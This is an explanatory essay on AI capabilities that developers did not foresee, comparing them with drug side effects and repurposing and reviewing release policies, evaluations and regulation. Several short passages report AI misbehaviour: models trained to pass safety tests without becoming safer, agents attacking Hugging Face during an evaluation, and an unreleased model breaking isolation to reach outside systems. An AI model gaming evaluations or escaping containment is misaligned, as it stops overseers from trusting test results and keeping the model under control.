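A few months matter because restrictions on access don't last. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, it wrote that it had not yet built the safeguards needed to release such models generally, and that it knew of no other developer that had. AISI found that an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, was 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking ability, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. If that gap holds, an open model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026. Defenders who had relied on the old trend would not have expected even a restricted model of this strength until November 2026.

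## Drug side effects and repurposing as a comparison

After Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, the White House drew up plans for government tests of such models. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the plans to how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. Others had compared AI to drugs years earlier, and the comparison extends beyond regulation. Like AI developers, drug companies sell products whose effects they only partly know, and people have found new effects decades after a company first made the molecule.

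### How a drug comes to do something nobody intended

Most drugs are small molecules that bind to a protein in the body and change what it does. Chemists usually target one protein because they expect blocking or activating it to help against a disease. They then test many molecules to find one that binds well and isn't too poisonous.

The molecule may also bind to other proteins, and the resulting off-target effects can be harmful or useful. *Whole proteome mapping of compound-protein interactions* gives the example of BIA 10-2474, an experimental drug that was meant to block an enzyme called FAAH and caused severe side effects in a clinical trial. It is normal for a drug to bind to several proteins, and the average FDA-approved drug has eight targets, according to *The C-C Chemokine Receptor Type 4 Is an Immunomodulatory Target of Hydroxychloroquine*.

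A drug can also have unexpected effects when it acts on its intended protein, because many proteins function in several organs. A molecule meant to relax blood vessels in the heart may also relax vessels elsewhere.

*Systematic identification of proteins that elicit drug side effects* estimates how often side effects come from a drug's main target and how often they come from other proteins. The study linked proteins to 732 side effects, then checked whether a drug's known targets could explain the side effects on its package insert. For drugs with a known main target, the method explained 35% of the pairs of drug and side effect. The main target alone accounted for 12%, other proteins alone for 15%, and both together for 8%. The main target was therefore involved in more than half of the explained pairs. The method could not explain the remaining 65% of pairs, so the true proportions may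 be quite different.

Sometimes a drug's unintended effect turns out to be a treatment. Repurposing means using a drug for a disease other than the one it was developed for. *Unlocking Novel Therapeutic Potential of Angiotensin II Receptor Blockers* reports that a new drug takes 10 to 15 years and roughly $1.8 billion to reach the market. This makes repurposing attractive, since an old drug already has safety data.

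### Sildenafil

Pfizer's chemists began looking for new heart drugs of this type in 1985 and first made sildenafil in 1989, according to *Identification of Sildenafil Compound in Selected Drugs*. They hoped it would treat angina, chest pain caused by too little oxygen reaching the heart. Trials began in 1991. Doses of 20 to 200 mg had only a weak effect on the circulation, and *The Potential Role of Sildenafil in Cancer Management through EPR Augmentation* adds that the drug showed no advantage over nitrates, the usual treatment.

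In early trials with repeated doses of sildenafil, healthy volunteers reported erections. By 1993 the drug's future as an angina treatment looked doubtful, and Pfizer turned to erectile dysfunction. The FDA approved sildenafil for this use in 1998, under the name Viagra.

The mechanism made the reports more credible. During sexual stimulation, nerves and blood vessels in the penis release nitric oxide, which raises the level of cGMP. This relaxes the surrounding muscle, and blood flows in. Sildenafil blocks PDE5, the enzyme that breaks cGMP down, so cGMP stays elevated for longer. The side effect therefore came from blocking the enzyme Pfizer meant to block, but in a different organ.

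Somebody might have predicted this, but they would have had only about a year to do so before the trials started. *Established and emerging therapeutic uses of PDE type 5 inhibitors* dates the discovery of nitric oxide's role in erections to 1990, a year after Pfizer's chemists made the compound.

The same mechanism has since led to other uses. Doctors now prescribe sildenafil for high blood pressure in the lungs, and some have tried it on patients whose fingers lose their blood supply in the cold. *PDE-5 Inhibitors in Scleroderma Raynaud Phenomenon and Digital Ulcers* describes a report in which eight of ten such patients improved within a few weeks, though the report had no comparison group.

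### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal made thalidomide in 1954 and tested it on animals. The drug calmed them, and even high doses killed few. *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* recounts that Grünenthal relied on these results when it printed leaflets in 1956 recommending the drug for pregnant women and for anxiety, poor concentration, tuberculosis and many other conditions. Thalidomide soon sold in more than 46 countries.

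In 1959, doctors reported malformations in newborns. At the end of 1961, Lenz in Germany and McBride in Australia suggested that thalidomide was the cause, and companies withdrew it from most markets within months. *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil* puts the number of affected children at about 10,000, while the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) puts it at 20,000.

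Thalidomide's harm depended on who took it and when. According to *Thalidomide—Then and Now*, the drug damages the embryo's ears if the mother takes it between 20 and 24 days after fertilisation, and the legs between 27 and 34 days. Even a trial with a hundred thousand men would not have revealed this harm. The animal tests didn't reveal it either. *Thalidomide-Revisited* notes that the company had confirmed the drug's safety only in rodents, and that the disaster first showed how differently species can react to the same medicine.

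The FDA did not approve thalidomide at the time. According to *Keeping Myeloma in Check*, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey objected because the drug could damage adults' nerves and the safety data were too thin. She had not identified the risk of birth defects, but her caution protected American children from it.

In 1965 a doctor named Sheskin gave thalidomide to leprosy patients as a sedative and saw that it also cleared up their skin lesions, according to *Thalidomide interaction with inflammation in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. The lesions were a symptom of erythema nodosum leprosum, a painful complication of leprosy. The FDA approved thalidomide to treat this complication in 1998.

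The discovery that thalidomide could treat multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, involved less luck. *Repurposing medicinal compounds for blood cancer treatment* describes how D'Amato, working in Judah Folkman's laboratory, found that thalidomide greatly reduces the growth of new blood vessels. Doctors eventually tried it on myeloma patients whom other treatments no longer helped, and some had lasting responses. In 2006, the FDA approved it for myeloma in combination with the drug dexamethasone. The thalidomide molecule was the same as it had been half a century earlier.

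### Searching for targets by computer

In 2007, Keiser and colleagues developed the similarity ensemble approach, a more systematic way to find a drug's unknown targets, and in 2009 they applied it to known drugs. The method describes each protein by the set of molecules known to bind to it. If a drug is chemically similar to the molecules in a protein's set, it probably binds to that protein too.

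A common measure of similarity is the Tanimoto coefficient. Software lists the structural features of two molecules, such as rings and particular groups of atoms, and divides the number they share by the number that occur in either:

$$T = \frac{c}{a+b-c}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of features in the two molecules, and $c$ is the number they share. If one molecule has 50 features, the other has 40, and they share 30, then $T$ is 30/60, or 0.5. The method compares the drug with every molecule in a protein's set and calculates the probability of finding so much similarity by chance. In the hydroxychloroquine study, the researchers accepted a prediction only if that probability was below $10^{-15}$. Their search led them to an immune system receptor that helps explain how this old drug works.

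Laboratory tests have confirmed many such predictions. In 2012, Lounkine and colleagues predicted unintended targets that might explain drugs' side effects, and about half of their predictions proved correct. That is a high rate, because a drug and a protein picked at random rarely bind.

Researchers have also used the method on drugs whose targets were missing from the databases. *Identification and Validation of Carbonic Anhydrase II* describes a survey of 1,431 approved drugs, of which 352 had no listed target. The method found targets for 308 of them, and the researchers could verify most of these in older publications.

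In a later, larger search, *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Driven Small Molecule Repurposing via Off-Target Prediction and Transcriptomics* predicted 27,371 interactions for 2,766 approved drugs, about ten per drug. Laboratory experiments confirmed 17,283 of them, or 63%. Nobody has reported testing the other 37%, so it is not known whether those predictions are correct.

These rates measure how often a prediction is right, but not how many targets the method misses. The method can't find a protein if chemists don't know of any molecules that bind to it, and binding in a test tube doesn't prove that a normal dose affects a patient. The neural network that Ye and colleagues trained on BIG-bench results had a similar limitation, since it could predict scores only for tasks that somebody had already run on some model.

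The human body makes a limited number of kinds of protein, so pharmacologists can hope to test a drug against nearly all of them one day. Language model developers lack this advantage because nobody can list every task that people might give a model.

### Where models resemble drugs

Pfizer's chemists knew more about sildenafil than a developer knows about a new language model, because they had chosen which enzyme to block and could say what effects that should have. Theory guided the design of both sildenafil and GPT-3, but Pfizer still needed trials to learn that the drug did little for angina, and OpenAI needed tests to learn which tasks the model could do.

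Trials are also too small to catch rare effects. Suppose a drug harms one patient in 10,000. A trial with 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including one such case, and the doctors might well attribute a single case to coincidence. Once a million people take the drug, there will be about a hundred cases. Dario Amodei's remark about deploying a model to a million people relies on the same arithmetic.

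Thalidomide is a closer parallel to most of the discoveries about language models, because its harm wasn't rare among the people at risk, but the testers had not created the conditions in which it appeared. Similarly, GPT-3's multiplication looked poor because OpenAI's tests had not asked for the intermediate steps, and running the same tests on ten times as many questions would not have revealed the ability.

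Sildenafil, often cited as an accidental discovery, does not fit the comparison very well, because volunteers noticed its effect on erections in an early trial, years before the drug went on sale. It is evidence that ordinary testing can reveal an effect nobody is looking for.

### Where they differ

The volunteers discovered sildenafil's effect just by taking the pill. But a model's ability stays hidden until somebody writes a prompt that calls for it, so a million people may use a model every day without noticing that it can find security holes.

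On the other hand, people can search for a model's abilities on purpose. A user can try fifty prompts in an evening at no risk to anyone's health, and a program can try thousands, whereas nobody could responsibly explore a drug this way. Such searches can uncover useful abilities much faster, but they also help people who are looking for harmful ones.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) emphasises another difference, that a drug stays the same while many AI systems keep changing. Developers retrain their models and users connect them to new tools, so test results go out of date. For example, AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack that the earlier version never finished.

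The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because drugs are also altered and combined. Small changes to thalidomide's structure produced lenalidomide and pomalidomide, which differ greatly from it in strength, and doctors combine drugs much as users combine a model with tools. But a drug company needs a new approval before it sells an altered molecule, whereas AI developers can release an altered model whenever they like. Even when a model stays fixed, people can still discover new capabilities in it. GPT-3's parameters were the same before and after players of AI Dungeon got it to multiply.

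Before a drug trial, FDA staff and the company also agree on end points, the measurements that will decide whether the drug works. For a cancer drug, the end point might be whether tumours shrink, and the trial enrols people who have that cancer. Some tests of models come close to this. Complete control of AISI's simulated network, for example, is a clear end point. But it covers only one ability, and a general-purpose model has no equivalent of a drug's intended patients, who all have the same disease.

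Restricting access to a drug also differs from restricting access to an AI model. American women who could become pregnant may take thalidomide only if they register, use two forms of contraception and have negative pregnancy tests. These rules protect patients from harm that they themselves want to avoid. By restricting Mythos Preview to selected organisations, Anthropic aims to exclude people who would use the model to hurt others, and those people have a motive to get around the restriction.

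### Proposals to approve models like drugs

The FDA got its power over new drugs because of disasters. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), it contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. After thalidomide, a 1962 amendment also required evidence that the drug works.

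The law puts the burden of proof on the company. Grünenthal's American partner had to show that thalidomide was safe, so Kelsey did not have to show that it was dangerous. People who want a similar system for AI find this feature the most attractive. In "An FDA for Algorithms", the legal scholar Andrew Tutt proposed such a system, arguing that complex drugs resemble algorithms whose workings nobody can see. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he favored creating an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability.

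The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 20 experts and recommended that regulators approve foundation models before companies can sell them. It drew its lessons mainly from the FDA's rules for the riskiest medical devices. The main obstacle it identified is that an approval gate works best after a risk becomes identifiable but before it has spread. Undiscovered abilities may become identifiable only through wide use, which also spreads them. The institute therefore wants regulators to stay involved from development until long after release, and to develop more exploratory tests.

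*Certified Safe* works out a detailed scheme, based mostly on the certification of aircraft:

1. A developer that plans to use more than a set amount of computing power applies for permission to train. It has to estimate how the model's capabilities will develop.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer designs an experiment for each.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
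4. If the model passes, the regulator issues conditions for its use and for continued safety measures.

The estimates in step 1 would give the regulator a useful warning. If a half-trained model already does things the developer didn't forecast, the regulator has reason to distrust the other forecasts. Step 2 is harder because a regulator can only demand an experiment for an ability that somebody has thought of. *Certified Safe* lists choosing a comprehensive set of requirements as one of five major challenges.

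The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, is more sceptical. It calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. In its view, FDA-style approval suits finished applications, such as a program for reading X-rays, much better than the general-purpose models underneath them. A regulator can check whether an application is safe and effective for its purpose, but nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model. The institute also cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's point that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. On this view, an approval process could be valuable even if it missed some abilities, because developers would have to investigate their models and hand over the results.

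Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson object to any such approval system and call it a recipe for technological stagnation. Part of the problem is that a clinical trial in several stages can cost tens of millions of dollars, which only large companies can afford. A similar expense would matter less to developers of the largest models, which already cost more than $100 million to train in 2024, than to small developers. Limiting approval to frontier models would spare most small companies but miss any dangerous ability in a smaller model.

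Drug-style approval let Kelsey refuse thalidomide because the evidence was thin, without knowing what was wrong with it. But a regulator who demanded proof that a language model has no undiscovered dangerous ability would have to refuse every model, because tests that find no such ability cannot prove there is none. The FDA avoids this problem by judging a drug's benefits and risks for a stated use. Doctors may then prescribe it for other purposes, as they did when they gave sildenafil to patients with cold fingers. These off-label uses supplement a drug's approved use, but a general-purpose model has no main use for a regulator to approve, so nearly everything people do with it is off-label.

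The US government has since moved away from the comparison. On 21 May 2026, about three weeks after Hassett compared the plans with drug approval, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order. The draft would have set up voluntary government access to the most capable models for 90 days before release, with the National Security Agency running classified tests. Görgen argues that the FDA comparison fails because the FDA can't drop its rules when they inconvenience companies. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that AI needs the same kind of independent testing as drugs. The two arguments are compatible, since Görgen describes what the government planned and Hatheway describes what it should do.

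Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that it asks companies to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, and that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing. In July the departing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Two weeks later, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering a body modelled on Finra, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator.

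## Rules for models whose abilities are not known in advance

Like drug approval, the European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act started from a product's purpose. It put the heaviest duties on AI systems for "high-risk" purposes such as hiring and policing. But a company may sell a language model as a writing assistant without knowing that it can also break into computers. Rules for writing assistants won't cover that ability, and neither will rules for hospitals and power stations, because an attacker can use the model from anywhere.

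Since 2019, companies and lawmakers have tried rules that don't require a complete list of what a model can do. The earliest gave people more time to find out.

### Staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model with 1.5 billion parameters in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI could study each model in use before it released a larger one, while everyone else had time to prepare. The company worried mainly about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media.

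During those nine months, OpenAI worked with four research partners, including a team at Cornell that studied how easily machine-generated disinformation fools people and one at Middlebury that studied what terrorists might do with GPT-2. OpenAI also watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Some people on them talked about misusing the model, but they showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI found almost no sign that anyone was acting on the idea. Meanwhile, users of the published versions had built tools for completing code, correcting grammar and answering medical questions.

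This is limited evidence that GPT-2 was harmless, since Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see what governments and other well-resourced groups were doing. When models are released from smallest to largest, people who study the smaller ones also learn little about abilities that only the largest version has. The delay could not last, because students at Brown University had already built and published a similar model.

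Bommasani and colleagues propose improving staged release by having a neutral board choose who gets early access, because a developer's own choice may cover too narrow a range of uses. Auditors chosen by the developer may also keep quiet about unflattering results for fear of losing access.

### The unexpected capabilities problem

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "Unexpected Capabilities Problem" to mean that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, both during development and after release. The white paper, published in July 2023 by 24 authors from AI companies, universities and think tanks, gives several reasons: some abilities improve suddenly as models grow, nobody can test every possible task, and users keep finding better prompts and tools for models already on sale. The last two reasons apply even if abilities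 improve gradually.

The proposed rules give developers duties at each stage of a model's life. A developer can't design a safeguard against a danger it doesn't know about, so it has to search for dangers before release. The search will miss some, so the developer has to keep looking afterwards and be able to withdraw the model. Waiting until release to start taking precautions is also risky, because thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, and running a stolen model costs far less than training one.

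The paper's example of a release protocol has four categories:

| Result of the assessment | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Severe risk very unlikely, even with later improvements | Release without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | Restrict who can get the parameters and monitor use closely, for example for 12 months |
| Severe risk in some uses | Check customers' identities, limit fine-tuning and block dangerous uses |
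| Severe risk that safeguards can't reliably contain | Keep the model secure and unreleased, and consider deleting it |

The second category deals most directly with undiscovered abilities. A model that passes its tests must still go through a period of probation before it counts as safe. How much a company would learn in a year of probation depends on whose findings it follows. Players of AI Dungeon found step-by-step arithmetic well within such a period, but researchers published controlled measurements only after it would have ended, so a company that followed only the academic literature would have ended the probation too early.

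Anderljung and colleagues want developers to repeat a lighter version of the risk assessment regularly after release, for instance every three months, and before any large update. Developers should also keep the legal and technical ability to withdraw a model at short notice. This limits what customers may use the model for. If a hospital depended on a model so heavily that switching it off would endanger patients, the developer could no longer withdraw it quickly after discovering a danger.

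To enforce these duties, they consider giving a supervisory authority the power to punish violations, and requiring licences to release or even develop the most capable models. Several of them worked for companies that would need such a licence. They warn that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold licences, and that a regulator that relies on industry experts may end up serving the industry.

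### Tests for a short list of dangers

A duty to search has to say what to search for. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, narrow the search to abilities that could contribute to harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Their list has nine entries:

- attacking computer systems
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
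- political strategy
- acquiring weapons
- planning over long periods
- developing other AI systems
- situational awareness, such as telling a test from real use
- spreading copies of itself

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposes testing whether a model has abilities that could cause extreme harm and whether it tends to use them harmfully. As a rule of thumb, a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if a malicious user, or the model itself in pursuit of harmful goals, could use its abilities to cause extreme harm. The rule applies even without evidence of malicious use or harmful goals.

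Testing would start before training, on smaller or older models that might give early warnings. The developer would then test the new model at regular intervals during training and could pause the run after a worrying result. Outside researchers and auditors would test it again before release. Some of these tests already existed. In one, a game called "Make-me-say", Google DeepMind had a language model try to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

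The approach makes the search manageable. A language model can do an enormous number of things, but far fewer of them could cause a catastrophe, and a safety team doesn't need to test for harmless abilities such as matching Swedish proverbs to German ones. The hacking ability of the 2026 models supports this approach, because it was on the 2023 list and both Anthropic and OpenAI found it in their own tests before they released the models.

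Testing for a list of dangerous abilities can still miss a danger that isn't on the list, or an ability that is on it but that the tests fail to bring out. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and give step-by-step prompting as an example of an ability that researchers overlooked for months. They also warn that the tests can do harm. An attacker could fine-tune a model on a published set of dangerous tasks, and a developer could train a model to pass the tests without making it safer, much as Volkswagen built cars that ran cleanly only during emissions tests.

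### Anthropic's promises about abilities it had not seen

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it had introduced the idea of such policies that year and that twelve companies now have one.

In its policy, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain dangerous ability, the company would put certain protections in place before going further. It grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. Anthropic left many details for later because its higher levels were for "systems that have never been built before", whereas even the highest biosafety levels apply to germs that already exist.

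The company had to repeat its tests at set intervals so that no model would cross a threshold unnoticed. One trigger was a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts improvements in algorithms as well as arithmetic operations. The tests also had to include a safety margin, designed to detect the danger while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous ability.

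Suppose a model trained with effective compute $C$ passes. Anthropic may continue to $4C$ before it has to test again, and the margin reaches to $6C$. Just before the next test, the remaining margin is therefore

$$\frac{6C}{4C} = 1.5.$$

That margin is small. Discovering one more cheap method worth a fivefold increase in compute, like most of those Davidson and colleagues reviewed, would use it up several times over.

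In practice, Anthropic couldn't calculate the margin reliably. In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, available on its website (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported that it had not designed its tests in one area with the sixfold margin in mind and had relied on rough predictions. Some tests also left out basic elicitation methods, including chain-of-thought prompting, which players of a text adventure had discovered more than four years before the review. Anthropic considered the resulting risk low.

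The second version of the policy, published with that review, relied less on tests chosen in advance and required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This is a sensible response to unknown abilities, because a model could no longer be judged far enough from a threshold just by failing a fixed set of tasks. But such a case becomes harder to make as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

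### What version 3.0 changed

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

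Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong protections, and Anthropic would have to match them. Neither promise applies if even one competitor is close behind and lacks strong protections.

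The new version keeps thresholds for dangerous abilities and the existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. It drops the lists of controls for future safety levels, which Anthropic had found too rigid. It also adds Risk Reports, which the company will publish every three to six months. These explain what its models can do, how it limits the risks and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks that remain. Outside experts must review the reports in some cases, but Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer make the main decisions.

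Opinions on the change differ. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments the company would not follow in practice. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. Both can be right, because a promise to stop is most useful to outsiders when stopping is expensive, which is also when a company is most likely to reconsider it.

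Another weakness of version 3.0 is that none of its four thresholds covers hacking. They cover help with familiar chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, opportunities for serious sabotage, and automated research. Yet six weeks after the policy took effect, Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview, mainly because of the model's hacking ability. Five days before that announcement, Anthropic had clarified in version 3.1 that it may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. A company needs that freedom when it finds an ability it did not list, but outsiders can't hold it to a pause that the policy leaves optional.

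### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose models that the 2021 draft lacked. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The developer can try to show that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

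Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them as a malicious user would. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, impose fines and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

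The Act allows for developers not knowing everything about a model when they release it. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under the EU rules to reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It also has to revise a report if post-training changes what the model can do or if connecting the model to other software increases the risk. However, OpenAI's framework concentrates on familiar dangers, which AESOP Academy (2026) lists as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model.

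### Why compute stands in for capability

Regulators can use training compute to decide which models must be tested, because developers plan it carefully before training starts. Regulating models by what they can do would make more sense, but if only models with dangerous abilities had to be tested, a developer would have to test a model to find out whether the rule applied to it. Anderljung and colleagues add that compute is a simple and objective measure, that it correlates with capability, and that a company able to pay for a very large training run can probably also pay for safety tests.

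A common estimate of the number of operations is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in training. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or 3% of the EU threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would take $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ and stay just below the threshold.

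Suppose this second model then gets extra training that uses 1% of the original compute and helps as much as a fivefold increase in compute would. The total rises only to about $6.4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, still below the threshold, but on the relevant tasks the model performs like one trained with more than $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, about three times the threshold.

A better harness adds nothing to training compute. Astra's two very different scores on the same puzzle games came from one trained model. Repeated attempts don't add to training compute either, because they use computing power after training. Developers also keep finding more efficient ways to train, so models trained just under the threshold become more capable each year. Anderljung and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold automatically as algorithms improve, though this would gradually extend the rules to smaller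 developers, who can less easily afford the tests.

These weaknesses matter less if the threshold is used only to determine who has to test for dangerous abilities. If a model far above it turns out to be harmless, the developer has only spent money on unnecessary tests. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is more serious, because nobody has to test it. If small models can recognise some of the flaws that Mythos Preview is credited with finding, as AISLE claims, a compute threshold can exclude models with part of a dangerous ability even when it covers the models that have all of it.

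### California and the other states

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU figure, and counts the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards that total. This partly accounts for post-training, but because the total measures compute rather than effect, a method that greatly improves a model with little compute adds little to it.

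The California law relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework each year that explains how they identify and limit catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. The EU law goes further by letting the Commission test a model and order its withdrawal. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. GovAI reports that the companies' own safety policies were a foundation for the California, New York and EU rules. This gave regulators something to build on, but it also means that the rules, like the policies, begin with known dangers.

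OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how it meets both the California and the EU requirements. The framework applies OpenAI's risk process to released models, but to models in internal use only when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. This leaves a gap in the period when a developer knows least about a new model. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, not serving customers, when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

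In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules based on capability and promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress acts (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Such rules would avoid the problems with using compute as a substitute for capability, but no one can tell whether they apply to a model until it has been tested. The law would therefore also need to say who has to test a model before its capabilities are known.

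### What nobody thought to test

The think tank Centre for Future Generations argues that policies such as Anthropic's are not enough because they rely on testing for specific capabilities. Its *AI governance challenges part 1* compares evaluators to people on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are. Even after finding twenty, they can't tell whether they are nearly finished. Any capabilities the evaluators miss are still in the model when the developer sells it.

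In one of its examples, two researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat the made-up word "SolidGoldMagikarp", and it defined "distribute" instead. The fault was harmless, but no reasonable set of safety tests would have included that word. The centre recommends adding measures that don't depend on tests, such as making companies liable for harm, controlling access to specialised chips, and doing the riskiest research in internationally supervised facilities. Liability doesn't require a court to have foreseen the ability that caused the damage. But it works only after the damage, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

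Monitoring after release is one reply to this objection. If customers use a model on the developer's servers, the developer can see what they ask and what the model answers. A user has already thought of the prompt, so the developer only has to recognise that the result matters. In 2024 Anthropic described a possible system in which a small, cheap model scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a more capable one. Such a system works best for dangers it has been told to look for. A new kind of misuse may look like ordinary programming or chemistry until it causes harm.

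A developer can also restrict access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This reduces the number of people who could misuse an unknown ability, but also the number who might discover it. A group of 5,000 vetted users will probably miss a use that only one person in 100,000 would think of, so the developer may widen access without learning much. Bommasani and colleagues' neutral board would help, since 5,000 people with different jobs and interests would try more things than 5,000 security engineers.

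### Safety cases before training

A third reply changes what the developer has to prove by requiring a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long made such arguments in industries where failures can kill people. A developer that lists failed attempts to find a danger also has to explain why those attempts were good enough, or why the system would be safe even if they missed something.

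In September 2026 OpenAI took up the idea of making safety cases for training as well as for release. A safety case for training is harder to make because before training there is no finished model to test. A developer can use forecasts from smaller models, but these cover only abilities that somebody has thought to measure. It can also argue from containment, which doesn't require a list of the model's possible abilities. If a model in training has no internet access, and several people have to approve any change to that, then many unknown abilities will do no harm outside the laboratory.

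A safety case based on containment needs the containment to hold, and the ability to break out of a computer system may be one that nobody has measured yet. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its isolation of models, their network access and their permissions after an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal test. The company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, and restarted it on 28 August. A safety case written before the incident might well have relied on isolation that turned out to be too weak.

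### Models that nobody can recall

All of these replies hold only if the developer still controls the model. Once a company publishes a model's parameters (weights), anyone can remove the safeguards from a copy and run it unmonitored. The Commission could order the company to withdraw the model, but the copies would remain on other people's computers.

A company can also lose control of a model's weights without choosing to. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service and planned to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened. Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its language model LLaMA in February 2023, and Anderljung and colleagues report that users had posted them on several websites within a week.

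Open weights also have large benefits, including helping people discover what models can do. Chowdhury and colleagues' search for unexpected behaviours and Kane and colleagues' audit by fine-tuning both relied on access to models' parameters. Publishing a model's weights therefore makes it more likely that somebody will find a hidden ability, but the developer can do little about it afterwards.

Anderljung and colleagues consider open release a public good for most models. For the most capable ones, they suggest waiting until open release is demonstrably safe, much as security researchers keep quiet about a software flaw until the maker has fixed it. The comparison is imperfect because those researchers know which flaw needs fixing. A developer whose model has an undiscovered ability has no known fix to wait for, so it can only set a waiting period in advance. It could offer the model to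 many different users through its own servers for a year, and publish the parameters only if they found no ability it would want to withdraw.
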